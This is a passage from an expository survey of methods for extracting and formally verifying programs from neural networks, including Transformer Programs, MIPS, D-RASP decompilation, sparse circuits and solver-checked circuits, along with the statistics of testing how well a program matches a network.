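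| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes | Error still found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | 100% | 100% | 100% | No, up to 7 symbols |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No, up to 6 symbols |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Order of frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
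| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |

The first counting program had a perfect test score, but a solver found that it failed on seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. This does not establish that they are correct on longer inputs.

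The solver was not always the best tool, even in such small domains. For a related counting task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of six symbols and did not finish checking those of seven within eight hours. There are only 279,936 inputs of seven symbols, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all of them instead.

The Python code corresponds to the network after the software has made the network's choices all-or-nothing, and this version can behave very differently from the network during training. In one addition run, the network got 90.5% of whole answers right while it could still mix options, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. In the related counting task, five training runs all passed 99.8% at some point, but only one ended with a perfect program.

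Some programs are also too long to understand as a whole, such as those for ordering symbols by frequency, which have more than 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a component that correctly counts four 4s. Before the program uses this count, the scores for second place are 15.89 for 3 and 15.80 for 4. The count then lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program puts 4 in second place. This explains one wrong answer, but not how the program ranks symbols in general.

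### Formulas instead of lookup tables

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer to produce shorter programs that can also handle continuous numbers. Each variable is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small feedforward units, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic.

After training, the software tests whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous number" or "copy the largest of the last three." For each feedforward unit, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. It then works backward from the output, replacing each component with its rule or formula, and drops components that contribute very little.

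One task is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code simplifies to

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

With its constants rounded to two decimals, such as 3.57 and −0.56, the code outputs about 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014 for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. These round to 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required, so four short calculations verify the program.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer scored 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. The failures included division by 3, with 67% accuracy, and a simulation of a magnetic force, with 2%. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, scored 100% on 21 tasks, but it can't handle continuous numbers. On five tasks with continuous numbers, such as computing the height of a falling object, the Discrete Transformer's programs had typical errors below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks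 whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes.

The restrictions can change which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, it normally used a formula built from a ReLU. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead.

A Transformer Program matches its final network by construction, but code extracted from a Discrete Transformer only approximates the network. The extraction software accepts a rule for an attention head if the rule holds at a large enough share of positions, and it fits formulas to recorded examples, so the rules and formulas can be wrong on other inputs. A proof about the code would apply to the network only with a bound on how much the two can differ. The tests also used inputs of only 10 numbers and usually one or two layers, and tasks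 that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

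## Can a program be recovered from a network trained in the ordinary way?

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's variables separate or its choices discrete. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) showed that software can sometimes turn such a network into code anyway. Its method, MIPS, which was compared with the Discrete Transformer above, works on small recurrent networks and relies on the hidden state encoding whole numbers or bits.

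### Finding whole numbers in a hidden state

MIPS starts from examples of a task and works in five steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify that network's weights while trying to preserve what it computes.
3. Look for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states.
4. Search for formulas that describe how these numbers change at each step.
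5. Put the formulas in a loop and write the result as Python code.

The weights need simplifying because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Instead of storing p and q, a network can store p + q and p − 2q, since later weights can recover p and q from them. MIPS changes coordinates so that the stored numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. This can make the code much easier to read. One program for adding up the last five inputs had updates such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480." In the simpler version, five variables hold the last five inputs and the program adds them.

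MIPS finds whole numbers by looking for a common step size. Suppose a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. MIPS therefore treats the stored values as 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the states form four clusters instead, MIPS can treat them as two bits. It tries all 24 ways of labeling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

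The hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers formed four such clusters, which can be described by two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The extracted program adds the way people learn at school, but in binary. At each step it takes the two input digits and the carry. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

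Michaud and colleagues translated this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that it correctly adds all 1,048,576 pairs of 10-bit numbers, apart from a final carry that doesn't fit into 10 bits. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, for which the evidence is a perfect score on a test batch of 65,536 examples.

The benchmark had 62 tasks, all of which a recurrent network could learn perfectly. Michaud and colleagues also gave them to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. For each task, the model received an input list and an output list of 10 elements each and had three attempts to write a program that fit them.

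| | MIPS solved | MIPS failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo solved | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo failed | 13 | 19 |

Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that extraction could find programs without any human code to learn from. Some of the programs were more complicated than necessary. For the AND of two bits, which a person would write as "c and d," MIPS produced a correct program with a six-case formula.

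MIPS failed in two main ways. Sometimes the hidden states were so noisy that a few entries in the resulting table of numbers were wrong, so no simple formula fit the table. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network computed with continuous quantities, so there were no whole numbers to find. The 32 tasks MIPS solved were also all very small, and none of their networks had a hidden state of more than seven numbers.

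### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer has no small hidden state to decode, and its features often overlap in the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues cited this overlap as a reason to design a special architecture. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in ordinary transformers. They rewrite the whole network as a program in a language called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then delete as much of the program as they can.

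The rewriting works because much of a transformer's arithmetic is linear and can be multiplied out, as one multiplies out brackets in algebra. At the start, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position. An attention score multiplies the stream at position i by the stream at position j, so it splits into four terms:

score(i, j) = A(tokenᵢ, tokenⱼ) + B(tokenᵢ, j) + C(i, tokenⱼ) + D(i, j)

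A, B, C and D are tables calculated from the network's weights. With an alphabet of 26 letters, for example, A has 26 rows and 26 columns, and each entry is the amount that one pair of letters adds to the score. Because the rows and columns stand for letters, the table's size doesn't depend on how many numbers the residual stream has, and it doesn't matter whether features overlap there.

The head uses the total score to average over positions. In the D-RASP program, the head averages the tokens and the positions separately. This creates two new variables, one for which tokens the head gathered and one for which positions they came from. A feedforward layer isn't linear, so the program keeps it as a function of all the variables so far. At the end, each variable adds to the score of every possible output token.

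Layer normalization interferes with this. Before a component reads the residual stream, the network subtracts the mean of the stream's values and divides by their standard deviation. For instance, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). The divisor depends on all the contributions at once, so the terms no longer separate.

Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the network can divide by a fixed constant instead, which makes this step linear too. They prove that if this substitution doesn't change what the network computes, the program is equivalent to the network. In a trained network, the assumption holds only approximately. The software looks for constants that change the output as little as possible, then tests whether the altered network still behaves like the original. So the proof of equivalence applies to the altered network, whose match to the original has been tested only on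 sampled inputs.

### Sixteen million lines

The full program grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each head makes a new variable out of every variable it reads, so four heads turn one variable into five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feedforward layer into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number again. A layer with four heads therefore multiplies the number of variables by 10. Because attention scores compare variables in pairs, the number of lines grows about a hundredfold with each further layer. Their formula gives these counts for a network with four layers of four heads:

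| Layer | Variables after this layer | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,018,000 |

The output takes another 20,002 lines, for a total of 16,201,616. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the same formula gives about 6 × 10^32 lines.

### Cutting the program down

To test whether a connection matters, the software cuts it by replacing its signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. If the output hardly changes, the network didn't need that connection.

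Testing every connection separately would take too long, so the software gives each one an adjustable gate and trains all the gates together. Training minimizes the difference between the pruned network's output and the original's, plus a penalty for every gate left open. A higher penalty gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. Huang and colleagues try many penalties and choose the shortest program that matches the original network on at least 90% of sampled inputs.

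The software avoids writing out the 16 million lines by starting with connections between whole heads and feedforward layers. Each connection stands for many lines, and the software expands only the connections that survive pruning. This pruning method comes from research on circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections said to produce one behavior. A circuit usually describes what the network does for one input template or length, while a D-RASP program covers inputs of many lengths.

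The last stage replaces the remaining tables with named rules where possible. For example, a table might closely resemble "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the same token." The rule stays if the program still matches the network well enough without the table. This makes the program shorter and can also let it work on longer strings, because a learned table covers only the positions it has rows for, while "the previous position" applies to strings of any length.

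Most of the operations did not fit a named rule. In the published programs, named rules replaced 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feedforward functions. The software simplifies the other tables by shrinking and rounding their entries. For the other feedforward functions, it shows a person some sample inputs and outputs. Many of the extracted programs therefore still contain a small neural network as one of their lines, and anyone verifying such a program would have to verify that network too. That should be easier than verifying the original network, since nearly all of these functions take only one variable as input.

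### Three extracted programs

The clearest example copies a string in which no token occurs twice. The input consists of a start marker, the string and a separator, after which the network has to repeat the string one token at a time. The extracted program works like this:

1. At every position, store the previous token.
2. Find the earlier position whose stored token is the same as the current token.
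3. Output the token at that position.

For the string 14, 23, 6, 9, the variables look like this once the network has repeated the first two tokens:

| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored previous token | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| Output | | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 |

At the second 14, the program looks for an earlier position that has 14 stored. It finds the 23 and outputs it. At the second 23, it finds the 6 in the same way. The program has special rules for the separator, where it outputs the first token of the string, and for the end, where it stops.

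Named rules replaced every table in this program, and its output matched the network's on 94% of sampled inputs. Researchers had already found the same mechanism in language models and named it an induction head. The program also shows why the string must not repeat a token. If 14 occurred twice, the program would find two matching positions and blend the tokens at both.

On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The three-line program averages over all the tokens so far to get each letter's share, then picks the letter with the highest share. Given "obro," it picks o. The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with essentially the same three.

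Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. Averaging gives it the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Because there is only one start marker, the program can convert these shares into counts, as in the letter-counting program for "hello." After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 3/5 for opening brackets, 1/5 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the marker. The difference between the bracket shares is twice the marker's share, so the current depth is two. A learned function then allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero. Huang and colleagues inferred these conditions from sample inputs to the function, so they are an unproved interpretation.

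### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they then tried to decompile the network that did best on long inputs. Length generalization here means at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Decompiled, if the network generalized | Decompiled, if it did not |
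|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Decompilation counts as a success if the program and the network give the same output at every position that matters, on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs. This test is stricter than counting tokens one by one, but it still measures fidelity and does not prove that the final program is equivalent to the network. Huang and colleagues call programs that pass it "causally faithful," although it compares only outputs. The stronger reason to think the program reflects the network's steps is that its lines come from particular heads and feedforward layers.

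The finished programs sometimes scored lower than the pruned versions. Replacing tables with named rules reduced the match from 92% to 80% for one network that solves three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts upward. Both readable versions fell below the 90% threshold that the pruned versions had passed.

Some of the failures in the last column are unsurprising, because the networks for parity and addition had not fully learned their tasks even on short inputs. The addition network got only about half of those right. Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative. For several tasks, Huang and colleagues trained two networks that were both perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but only one generalized to longer inputs. In each case, they could decompile only the network that generalized.

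Even this comparison is biased against networks that fail on long inputs. The program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, where such a network may behave too erratically for any short program to reproduce. So Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and required a match only on the short inputs. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, so their inner workings seem to be complicated even where their answers are right.

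Repeated training from different random starting weights showed that the link is strong but not exact. The table gives results for 10 networks per task, all with the same design.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
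| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting upward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three networks trained to copy strings without repeated pairs generalized but could not be decompiled. Two of the 10 networks trained on the interleaved task could be decompiled, although none of the 10 generalized. The extracted programs were often similar across networks, so they probably don't depend much on chance differences in training.

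A network can also change its program while its accuracy stays the same. In one training run on copying strings without repeated pairs, an early version of the network compared the current token and the previous token separately and added the two scores. The final version used a more complicated method that combined three neighboring tokens into one variable. The program recovered from the early version matched that network on 99% of inputs, compared with 91% for the final version. An engineer who wants a readable program might do better to stop training earlier.

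### Short programs and length generalization

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. The intuition is that a rule such as "find the same token earlier and output the one after it" works at any length, while a collection of special cases learned from short inputs probably doesn't.

Later work made the idea more precise with C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) writes such a comparison as

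λ₁ × #φ₁ + … + λₖ × #φₖ ≥ C

where #φ is the number of positions at which condition φ holds, and the λs and C are constants. "There are more 1s than 0s," for example, becomes #1 − #0 ≥ 1. Programs can also use the result of one comparison as a condition in the next. According to a theorem that *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) takes from earlier work, a C-RASP program with k levels of this kind can define a language exactly when a transformer with k layers and fixed numerical precision can recognize it.

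That theorem is about what transformers can compute and doesn't establish what they learn to compute in training. A trained network might sort long lists correctly by a method very different from the short program. Huang and colleagues therefore look inside trained networks. They also prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, which ignores positions and rounds its values, can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, so the programs they extract can be compared with the ones the theory predicts. The program they extract for copying, for instance, is the one earlier researchers had proposed.

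Huang and colleagues' results are good evidence that small transformers often generalize by running something close to a short program, but weaker evidence that a network without a short program will not generalize. They regard the networks they could not decompile as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers" rather than a failure of the method, because in their view a network that relies on rough heuristics has no short program to find.

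This can't fully explain why decompilation failed on the five formal languages, since the networks trained on them were perfect on long test inputs. The obstacle each time was layer normalization, which the software could not replace with a linear step. One of these languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12 all decompiled into versions of the same algorithm, so a short program for depth 3 certainly exists. Either the depth-3 network uses a different method, or it uses a similar one that the software could not extract. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program when layer normalization matters, though they think this is uncommon.

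Another of the five languages requires the last symbol other than 2 to be a 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, so decompilation failed, as the theory predicts. But the network also scored perfectly on long inputs, which the theory does not predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings may have been too easy to reveal the network's errors.

Decompilation works best on networks that already behave well far beyond their training data, and it tends to fail on those with faults that verification is meant to find. The automata extracted from recurrent networks likewise grew huge when the network had learned its task badly. A program that matches a faulty network only on short inputs doesn't solve this, because it doesn't reproduce the network's errors on longer ones.

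All of these networks were small and trained on a single task, and the method so far applies only to transformers that encode positions the way GPT-2 does. Most current language models encode them differently. Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably cannot be decompiled into a short program, because its training data are too varied. They think it more likely that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are one reason to think so. They have not yet tried to extract such programs.

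## Can parts of a language model be replaced by code that has been verified?

Even if a whole language model does too many different things to be decompiled into a short program, some of its parts may follow simple rules. For example, an attention head might always attend to the previous word. If researchers can write such a rule as code and run the code in place of the head, they can analyze that part of the model like any other program.

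### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. For each head, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on simple stories and record the head's attention weights.
2. Give the language model a summary of these weights and ask for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of weights.
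3. Show the language model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for a revision.
4. Test both versions on new sentences and keep the better one.

The whole set of programs cost about $150. To measure how well a program matches a head, Hayes and colleagues compare the two tables of weights entry by entry:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

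Suppose an attention head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the program gives all its weight to the first token. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

Hayes and colleagues also tried each program on every other head in the same model. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head fit better than the head's own. Using the best program for each head, they report an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. However, their appendix gives averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were harder to match. An overlap of 69% means the program puts roughly 18% of the attention weight on the wrong tokens.

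They then ran the programs inside the models in place of attention heads, starting with the programs that matched their heads best. Each program replaced only its head's attention weights, and the network still computed the values that the head copies. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this is like going from 20 options to 23. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce the scores. But each set had only 200 questions, so the tests could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

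Many of the successful replacements may also have been easy. A large share of the heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. In GPT-2 and the two Llama models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first position contains no information about the rest of the text. A head that attends only to the first token therefore adds almost the same thing whatever text follows. In TinyLlama, until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, the programs did no better than deleting the heads.

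Hayes and colleagues did not prove anything about their programs. Some proofs could be difficult because the programs may call spaCy, a language-processing library that itself uses trained networks to analyze grammar. The programs also leave the feedforward layers unchanged. Researchers often study those layers through more readable replacement networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) computes certified bounds on how far such replacements can differ from the layers of GPT-2.

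### Language models with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model whose parts are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

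Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the circuit's typical probability for the correct token at about 86%. They fixed each removed unit at its average value. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

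The clearest circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quote, using nine connections. An early feedforward layer computes two numbers at each token. The first is positive at any quote mark, and the second is positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening quote and copies the second number to the end of the string, where it determines which quote mark the model predicts.

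Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one opening bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids this problem because it compares the share of brackets with the share of start markers, and both shrink at the same rate.

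Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities." Making a model of a given size sparser also makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), this is still difficult. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

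Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the stored quote type in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

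In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of a sparse model can be explained one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a Python function to recognize such places. To pass, a function had to pick out no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only in those places had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%.

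Functions reliably passed tests on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the feedforward layers of OpenAI's sparse model. In another pair of models with the same design, the share was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Each function describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, so it could not replace the weight.

### When a small circuit is misleading

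A circuit that performs a task on its own may not be what the full model uses for it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using small models trained on stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a boy continues with "is" and one about a girl with "when." This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 units, compared with about 10 units for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she."

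Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him," in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many pruned circuits were wrong on almost all of those sentences. A solver could prove such a circuit correct on every sentence used for pruning, even though the circuit uses a method that the full model doesn't.

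Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that sparse training itself may not be. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed units to zero instead of to their average values. This made the circuits smaller, but Drori later suspected that it also made them less faithful.

### Four properties to prove

Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* turns claims about circuits into statements that a solver can prove or refute. Each statement covers a finite set of prompts and a choice between a few candidate tokens, such as the two kinds of quote. Somani checks four properties:

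| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The circuit chooses the same token as a short reference program on every prompt |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Invariance | Changing tokens that are irrelevant to the task never changes the choice |
| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual stream never change the choice |

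Several parts of a standard transformer are hard to express in a form that a solver can handle, so Somani replaced them. Instead of softmax, Somani used sparsemax, which turns attention scores into weights without exponentials. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. Somani also replaced layer normalization and the feedforward units with versions built from linear pieces.

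Somani first tried this on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The extracted circuit for closing quotes had three connections, and the one for choosing between square and curly closing brackets had six. These connections join whole layers or similar blocks, so each one contains much more than a connection in Gao and colleagues' circuits. The solver proved all four properties for both circuits. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so a computer could check equivalence by trying them all. The solver was more useful for robustness, which covers infinitely many small changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs.

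A model the size of GPT-2 also trained stably with these replacements, with a perplexity about 22% higher than that of an ordinary model trained the same way. But its circuits were too complicated for the solver. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and solvers struggle when both numbers in a product are unknown.

### A program that fit all the data

When a solver can't handle a circuit, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit's choices, then uses the solver to compare this imitation with a candidate program. The program describes the full model only if, on every prompt in the domain, the circuit matches the model, the imitation matches the circuit, and the program matches the imitation.

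Somani searched for a program that describes a circuit for tracking quotes, and found one that agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver then found a counterexample with three tokens: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quote, as a person probably would, but the circuit chose a single quote. The program was therefore an incorrect description of the circuit, even though it may have been a better rule for closing quotes.

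No other program in the search space matched the circuit on the whole domain either, though a more complex one might. On a bracket-counting task, the same method found a short program and proved that it matched the imitation on every input in the domain.

### Circuits that failed on fresh prompts

For the GPT-2-sized model, Somani chose circuits using a set of development prompts and then tested them on fresh prompts, using each fresh set only once. Circuits that had been right on every development prompt failed this test, scoring 247 out of 256 in one round and 255 in a later one. Even a perfect score would not have ruled out errors, since a circuit that fails on 1% of prompts has about an 8% chance of being right on all 256 random ones.

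Somani had been choosing the smallest circuit that was right on all the development prompts. After several bracket circuits had each failed on a single prompt, Somani switched, before the next test, to choosing the circuit that was furthest from making a mistake on its most difficult prompt. The resulting bracket circuit was right on every fresh prompt, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it does little to show which parts of the model perform the task. The quote circuit still missed one prompt.

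### Installing a program, and the bypass problem

Somani then built a new mechanism instead of trying to describe the existing one. In a "program head," a written rule replaces the queries and keys that normally determine which tokens the head attends to. The rule can refer to particular tokens and positions. It could be, for example, "attend to any earlier quote mark."

But the model can give correct answers without using the installed program, which Somani calls a bypass. In experiments with small models, training only for correct answers could make the program irrelevant, so that removing it made no difference. Training the model to depend on particular attention heads didn't reliably solve the problem, because the mechanism could move to a different head.

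For the larger model, Somani froze every parameter outside the program heads. Training could adjust only what these heads copy and how they write it to the residual stream. Call the original model M, the modified model M′, and the operation of removing the chosen heads R. Then

R(M′) = R(M)

The two models differ only inside those heads, so removing the heads from either one leaves the same network. Training therefore cannot have created a new bypass in the rest of the model.

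Replacing heads with a program also cannot remove routes the model already had around those heads. Somani removed two heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9, from the original model, and it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 quote prompts. By the equation above, the modified model must do equally well without its program heads, so the program can be essential to at most 24 of its correct answers. When Somani instead removed the whole quote circuit from the original model, it was right on only 710 prompts, or 55%, not much better than guessing between two quotes. The model therefore relied heavily on the circuit, but it had other routes through the circuit that did not need the two heads.

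Researchers have found similar backups elsewhere in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to," the model uses several heads to copy the name "Mary." *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that another head normally adds only 0.07 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, but adds 0.21 after the main heads are removed. Such backups are easy to overlook because some methods of finding circuits miss components when there is more than one way to produce the same result, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes.

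### The verified quote circuit

After installing the program, Somani extracted the quote circuit again. This time it had three connections, and all four properties held on the full set of 1,280 prompts. The whole check took about 67 seconds.

The proof was fast because the written rule determines which positions the program heads read for any given prompt, which eliminates products of unknown queries and keys. The input to each feedforward unit is then a known number, and its sign shows which linear piece applies. The software can therefore calculate the circuit's output exactly, using fractions instead of rounded decimals, and the solver doesn't need to search.

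Robustness needs one more step, because it allows the final residual stream to vary. Somani had already removed layer normalization from the model by gradually replacing its changing divisors with constants. The difference between the two quotes' scores is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the correct quote leads by m and the weights in this sum are w₁, w₂ and so on, changing every number by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most

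ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The choice stays the same as long as this is less than the lead, m. For example, if the lead is 3 and the absolute weights add up to 60, changing each number by less than 0.05 cannot alter the choice.

The proof covers only the three-connection circuit's choice between two kinds of quote, with all other contributions set to zero. The model may choose differently when its other parts are active, or prefer some other token. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to build the new mechanism, including all those from the final round of development and testing, so the result provides no evidence about unseen prompts.

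Somani has not tested the method on ordinary language models with softmax attention, but suggests it might work on them because the proof never has to represent the frozen parts of the model. Somani emphasizes that the proof covers only a circuit in a modified model, on a declared set of prompts.

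## How can one tell whether the extracted program does what the network does?

The usual test is to run the program and the network on a sample of inputs and count how often they agree. Suppose they agree on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs. If their true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the tests cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

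p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses the same formula for side effects that no patient in a small medical trial has shown. For 3,000 tests without a disagreement, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.1%, so the program could still differ from the network about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a disagreement.

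The formula holds only if nobody used the test inputs to choose the program. Somani's circuits for GPT-2 were right on every development prompt because Somani had selected them for that, and some failed on new prompts. Many published comparisons also accept a much weaker match. For example, the 90% threshold for D-RASP programs allows a mismatch on one input in ten.

Tests of language models can miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behavior, so the behavior doesn't have to appear during testing. The highest of these probabilities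 rises predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. A similar method might help estimate rare disagreements between a program and a network, but it would still assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones.

### When the inputs change

A program can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and then diverge from it on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen et al., 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on strings of brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the network had to predict which kind should close a bracket opened at least 10 positions earlier.

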